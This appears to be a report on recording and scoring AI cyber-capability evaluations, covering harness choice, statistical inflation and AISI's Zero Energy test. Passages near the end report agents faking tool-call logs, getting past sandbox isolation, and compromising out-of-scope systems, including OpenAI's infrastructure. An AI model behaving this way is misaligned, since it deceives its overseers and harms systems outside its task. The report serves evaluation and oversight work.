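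Developers who want to keep their prompts or harness code private can publish a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and show the file itself only to authorised reviewers. Gertler and colleagues compare this kind of disclosure to the lists of components that software suppliers provide, which are incomplete but have made supply chains easier to audit. No law that they examined prescribes a common harness record, so they think pressure will most likely come from leaderboards and large buyers that require disclosure.

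#### How attempts become a score

AISI describes one of its charts as showing the average success rate on 70 tasks, with five attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. This description gives most of the budget, but "average success rate" on its own could mean either the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of tasks solved at least once. For a model with a 30% chance of success on every attempt, the first figure would be 30% and the second about 83%.

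The choice between counting challenges solved at least once and averaging success rates can reverse a ranking. Irregular's 22 Atomic challenges test single hacking skills. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 at least once, while in a later assessment the newer GPT-6 Astra solved 20. Yet GPT-6 Astra had a higher average success rate in all three skill areas, including 100% against 85% in finding and exploiting flaws. A model that nearly always solves 20 challenges and never solves the other two can have a higher average than one that solves each of the 22 only occasionally.

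A report should also give the uncertainty in its scores. NIST illustrates one way of doing this, in its publication AI 800-3, with data from 22 language models on three general benchmarks. It uses a generalised linear mixed model, which in its simplest form estimates an ability for each model and an easiness for each task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the task

Here p is the chance that the AI model solves the task. NIST finds that such statistical models often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Cyber evaluators could add a term for the harness if they had run several AI models in several harnesses.

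#### Reading the failures

The last item in the record takes the most work, but it shows how far to trust a low score. Suppose a model solves 40% of its tasks, and a researcher reads 30 randomly chosen failures and finds none that the harness caused. The harness then probably caused fewer than 10% of all the failures. Since 60% of the tasks failed, harness faults probably lowered the score by no more than about 6 points. This estimate requires a random sample, so it would not hold if the researcher read only the shortest or most puzzling logs.

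A report should also state who writes the logs. Gertler and colleagues describe an independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 cyber tests, which found that agents had shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained some faking, all of it small in scale. Gertler and colleagues recommend keeping the record of changes where the agent can't write to it. An evaluator should still compare the log with the actual state of the machines, because secure storage can also preserve false entries.

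### Fixed-harness, best-harness and ladder reporting

Few readers will study all eleven items, so the choice of headline number matters. The simplest is a fixed-harness rate, which is a model's score in one stated harness that the evaluator uses for every model. It has the same advantages and limits as any locked-harness comparison.

Irregular instead reports the best-harness rate for FrontierCyber, which is closer to what a skilled attacker could get. But this rate depends on how many harnesses the evaluator tried, and Irregular's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't give that number. The assessment also groups the rates into four difficulty bands. A reader needs to know whether the best harness was chosen once overall or separately for each band, since choosing separately makes it more likely that lucky results raise the score.

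#### How choosing the best harness inflates the score

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any task in each of five harnesses. An evaluator runs each harness once on 40 tasks, then tests the highest-scoring harness on 40 other tasks.

| Harness | Solved of the first 40 | Solved of the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | |
| B | 24 | 20 |
| C | 20 | |
| D | 17 | |
| E | 21 | |

The evaluator who stops after the first 40 tasks reports a best-harness rate of 60%. Harness B was only lucky, and on the tasks that played no part in the choice it falls back to 50%. These numbers are typical. If N is the number of tasks and p the true success rate, the expected score of the winner is roughly

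p + c × √(p(1 − p) / N)

where c is about 0.56 for two equally good harnesses, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With five harnesses and 40 tasks, the inflation averages about 9 points. With 400 tasks it would be about 3. It is also smaller when the model always solves some tasks and never solves others, because luck then has less effect.

Rerunning harness B on the first 40 tasks would remove the luck of the first run, but it wouldn't show whether B suits those tasks unusually well, which is especially likely if someone tuned it on them. Testing B on held-out tasks, which the evaluator sets aside until after choosing the harness, deals with both problems.

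Testing on only half of the tasks gives a less precise result. The evaluator can recover some precision by choosing a harness on the first half and testing it on the second, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. If the evaluator chooses a different harness each time, the average measures the method of choosing rather than any single harness.

Held-out scores can also be biased, but downward, because noise in the first round sometimes leads evaluators to pick a harness that isn't the best. On average, the held-out score is no higher than the true rate of the best harness tried, and the winning first-round score is no lower. Publishing both gives readers a rough range. The higher figure is safer for decisions about risk thresholds.

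#### A ladder of settings

The most informative headline result is a series of scores. The first is for the chat baseline, the second is for the minimal-agent baseline, and each later score adds one more change, up to the strongest setting. Readers can find the setting closest to the use they care about, and can see when most of a gain came from something as ordinary as access to a command line.

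The gain measured for each component depends on the order in which components are added. Suppose a minimal agent scores 20%, or 25% with retrieval, 40% with a better harness, and 60% with both. If retrieval is added first, it contributes 5 percentage points and the harness 35. If the harness is added first, each contributes 20. An evaluator who wants to credit a gain to one component should therefore test all four combinations, and one who can't should avoid claims about how much any one component contributes.

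Ladders are also expensive to run, especially on long tasks. A reasonable compromise is to report the fixed-harness rate and the held-out best-harness rate together in the headline, and to run the full ladder on a smaller sample of tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that people read a single agent score in three ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of progress in the field, and as a property of the whole agent. They consider only the last reading well defined for a single score. Reporting two rates and naming the harness for each at least makes it harder to mistake the agent's performance for the model's.

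### The record for Zero Energy

AISI's test of OpenAI's models on Zero Energy is a good example of what to record because its headline result is so simple. The range is a simulated company network with good security. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs.

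The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the models, the target and the state of the safeguards. It leaves out the harness, prompts, budget and number of agents, which is reasonable for a short abstract. The table adds details from AISI's announcement and the press coverage, and its last column lists what to look for in the full technical report.

| Item | Stated | To look for in the full report |
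|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, with cyber safeguards disabled | Any difference from the released GPT-6.2 Astra, and whether trained refusals remained |
| Weights changed | Not in the abstract | Any training for the test |
| Prompts | Not in the abstract | What the models knew about the network |
| Harness and version | Not in the abstract | Name, version, and handling of long sessions |
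| Tools | The models built or repaired some of their own | The tools they started with |
| Information access | Not in the abstract | Internet access or saved documents |
| Number of agents | Not in the abstract | Contexts per run |
| Budget | Median successful run: 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra | The caps |
| Attempts | 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 of 11 completed for GPT-6 Astra, none for GPT-5.6 Sol | The number of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol |
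| Scoring | Counts of runs that solved the range | How far the failed runs got |
| Failures inspected | An infrastructure problem stopped one GPT-6 Astra run | Why GPT-5.6 Sol failed |

The attempts entry should give both the number of runs started and the number completed, so that readers can decide how to count unfinished runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The success rate is 100% if that run is left out and 92% if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out is fair if the problem had nothing to do with the model, but would be misleading if the model had crashed the system.

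The success counts can't separate the two Astra models, because twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, and eleven out of eleven with one as low as about 72%. The time and cost figures suggest a difference, since GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run took almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's. A time cap could also matter, because with a 24-hour limit GPT-6 Astra would have lost at least half of its successes, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have kept at least half.

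GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range was not easy for every recent model, but Sol may still be able to solve it. If Sol also had 12 runs, its true success rate could be as high as about 26%.

Two facts about the target affect how to read the result but are hard to capture in a score. Zero Energy had no active defenders, so the runs don't show whether either model could avoid or outlast people trying to stop it. The range also contained a misconfiguration, which appears to have given the models an unintended foothold inside the network. This is consistent with AISI's description of the range as having no deliberately planted route to compromise. Real networks contain misconfigurations too, so a run that used the foothold still demonstrates a real skill, but it is weaker evidence that the model could break into a network without one. The clearest way to report this would be to count the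 runs that relied on the foothold separately from the rest.

Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This finding came from reading what the agents did, and could not have come from success counts.

### Two benchmarks that changed between scores

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in real web software. Published scores on it run from about 10% in 2025 to about 90% in 2026, but they come from different task versions, task subsets and agents, so the ninefold difference doesn't measure how much the models improved.

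Fan and colleagues, who write the name as CVEBench, show how much a score can vary when the task version stays the same. All their tests on it used version 2.1, and the results ranged from 12.5% to 45%. These are the scores for one of the four models, Kimi-K2.5:

| Setup | Attempts | Flaw not described | Flaw described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal agent | 1 | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| Minimal agent | 16 | 20.0% | 37.5% |
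| CyAgent, a single agent | 4 | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| T-Agent, a team of agents | 4 | 35.0% | 37.5% |
| CyberEvolver, which rewrites its own harness | Up to 16 | 37.5% | 45.0% |

The top-left and bottom-right scores differ by almost 27 points, although both used the same model weights and the same 40 pieces of software. On a carelessly labeled chart, they could look like scores from two generations of model. Leaving out failed tasks would widen the gap further. If an agent solves 30 of 40 tasks and the evaluator excludes six of the failures as unsuitable for the test machines, the score rises from 75% to 88%.

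The move from 10% to 90% probably still reflects a large improvement in the models. None of the setups Fan and colleagues tried got these models above 45%, and other cyber tests also show rapid progress over the same period. But the two published scores don't measure the size of that improvement.

An evaluator can estimate it by running the old model in the new setup. The total change then has two parts:

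new model, new setup − old model, old setup = (new model, new setup − old model, new setup) + (old model, new setup − old model, old setup)

The first part is the effect of changing the model in the new setup, and the second is the effect of changing the setup for the old model. For example, in Irregular's first FrontierCyber assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%). When Irregular later tested GPT-6 Astra, it compared both models on the same newer snapshot of the benchmark, where Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15.0%) and Astra solved 86 (38.1%).

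The matched comparison shows a gain of about two and a half times, whereas the original headline scores in the two announcements, 9.6% and 38.1%, suggest a fourfold gain. Of the 28-point difference between the headline scores, 23 points come from changing the model and 5 from changes between Sol's two assessments. The added challenges may explain those 5 points, but so could extra runs or a better harness. A report should therefore state the version of the benchmark as well as the version of the model.

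### Recording conduct as well as capability

The harness can also affect whether an agent stays within the limits of its task. During OpenAI's internal cyber tests in July 2026, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and other organisations' systems. The tests ran without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products.

OpenAI then built an evaluation of this behaviour. Gertler and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, the models' measured tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could be more than 100 times lower in a production harness with its system prompt than in the research setup. They caution that the figure comes from the developer, applies to one evaluation and doesn't establish a general safety factor.

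The harness and the system prompt changed together, so the figure can't show which mattered more. Prompt wording alone may have a large effect. In the AISI experiment that Socket reported, telling GPT-6 Astra not to use the internet cut its attacks on simulated outside projects about thirtyfold, with no reported change of harness.

Very low rates are also hard to measure. If an agent goes out of scope in 20% of runs in a research harness, a 100-fold fall in the production harness would leave 0.2%. An evaluator who ran the production harness 100 times would have about an 82% chance of seeing no violations, and couldn't reliably tell a 100-fold fall from a 30-fold one. A report that claims such a low rate should give the number of runs and the number of violations.

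A record of an agent's conduct should describe two parts of the harness, the sandbox and the permission rules, in more detail than a capability record usually would. The sandbox uses software to limit what the agent can reach, and the permission rules set what it may do within those limits without asking. Gertler and colleagues keep the two separate because they fail separately. An agent can delete important files without leaving its sandbox, and an approval rule can't stop a process that has already escaped. The record should give the settings of both, the wording of any instruction about scope, and every out-of-scope action, including those in runs that captured the flag.

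A low violation rate in a production harness is useful evidence about the product in that configuration, but much weaker evidence about what the same model would do for an attacker, who can remove the system prompt and write a new harness. A high rate in a research harness does not predict how often customers will see the behaviour. Where possible, an evaluator should measure capability and conduct in the same runs, because a harness that prevents out-of-scope actions might also prevent some legitimate steps that a task requires.
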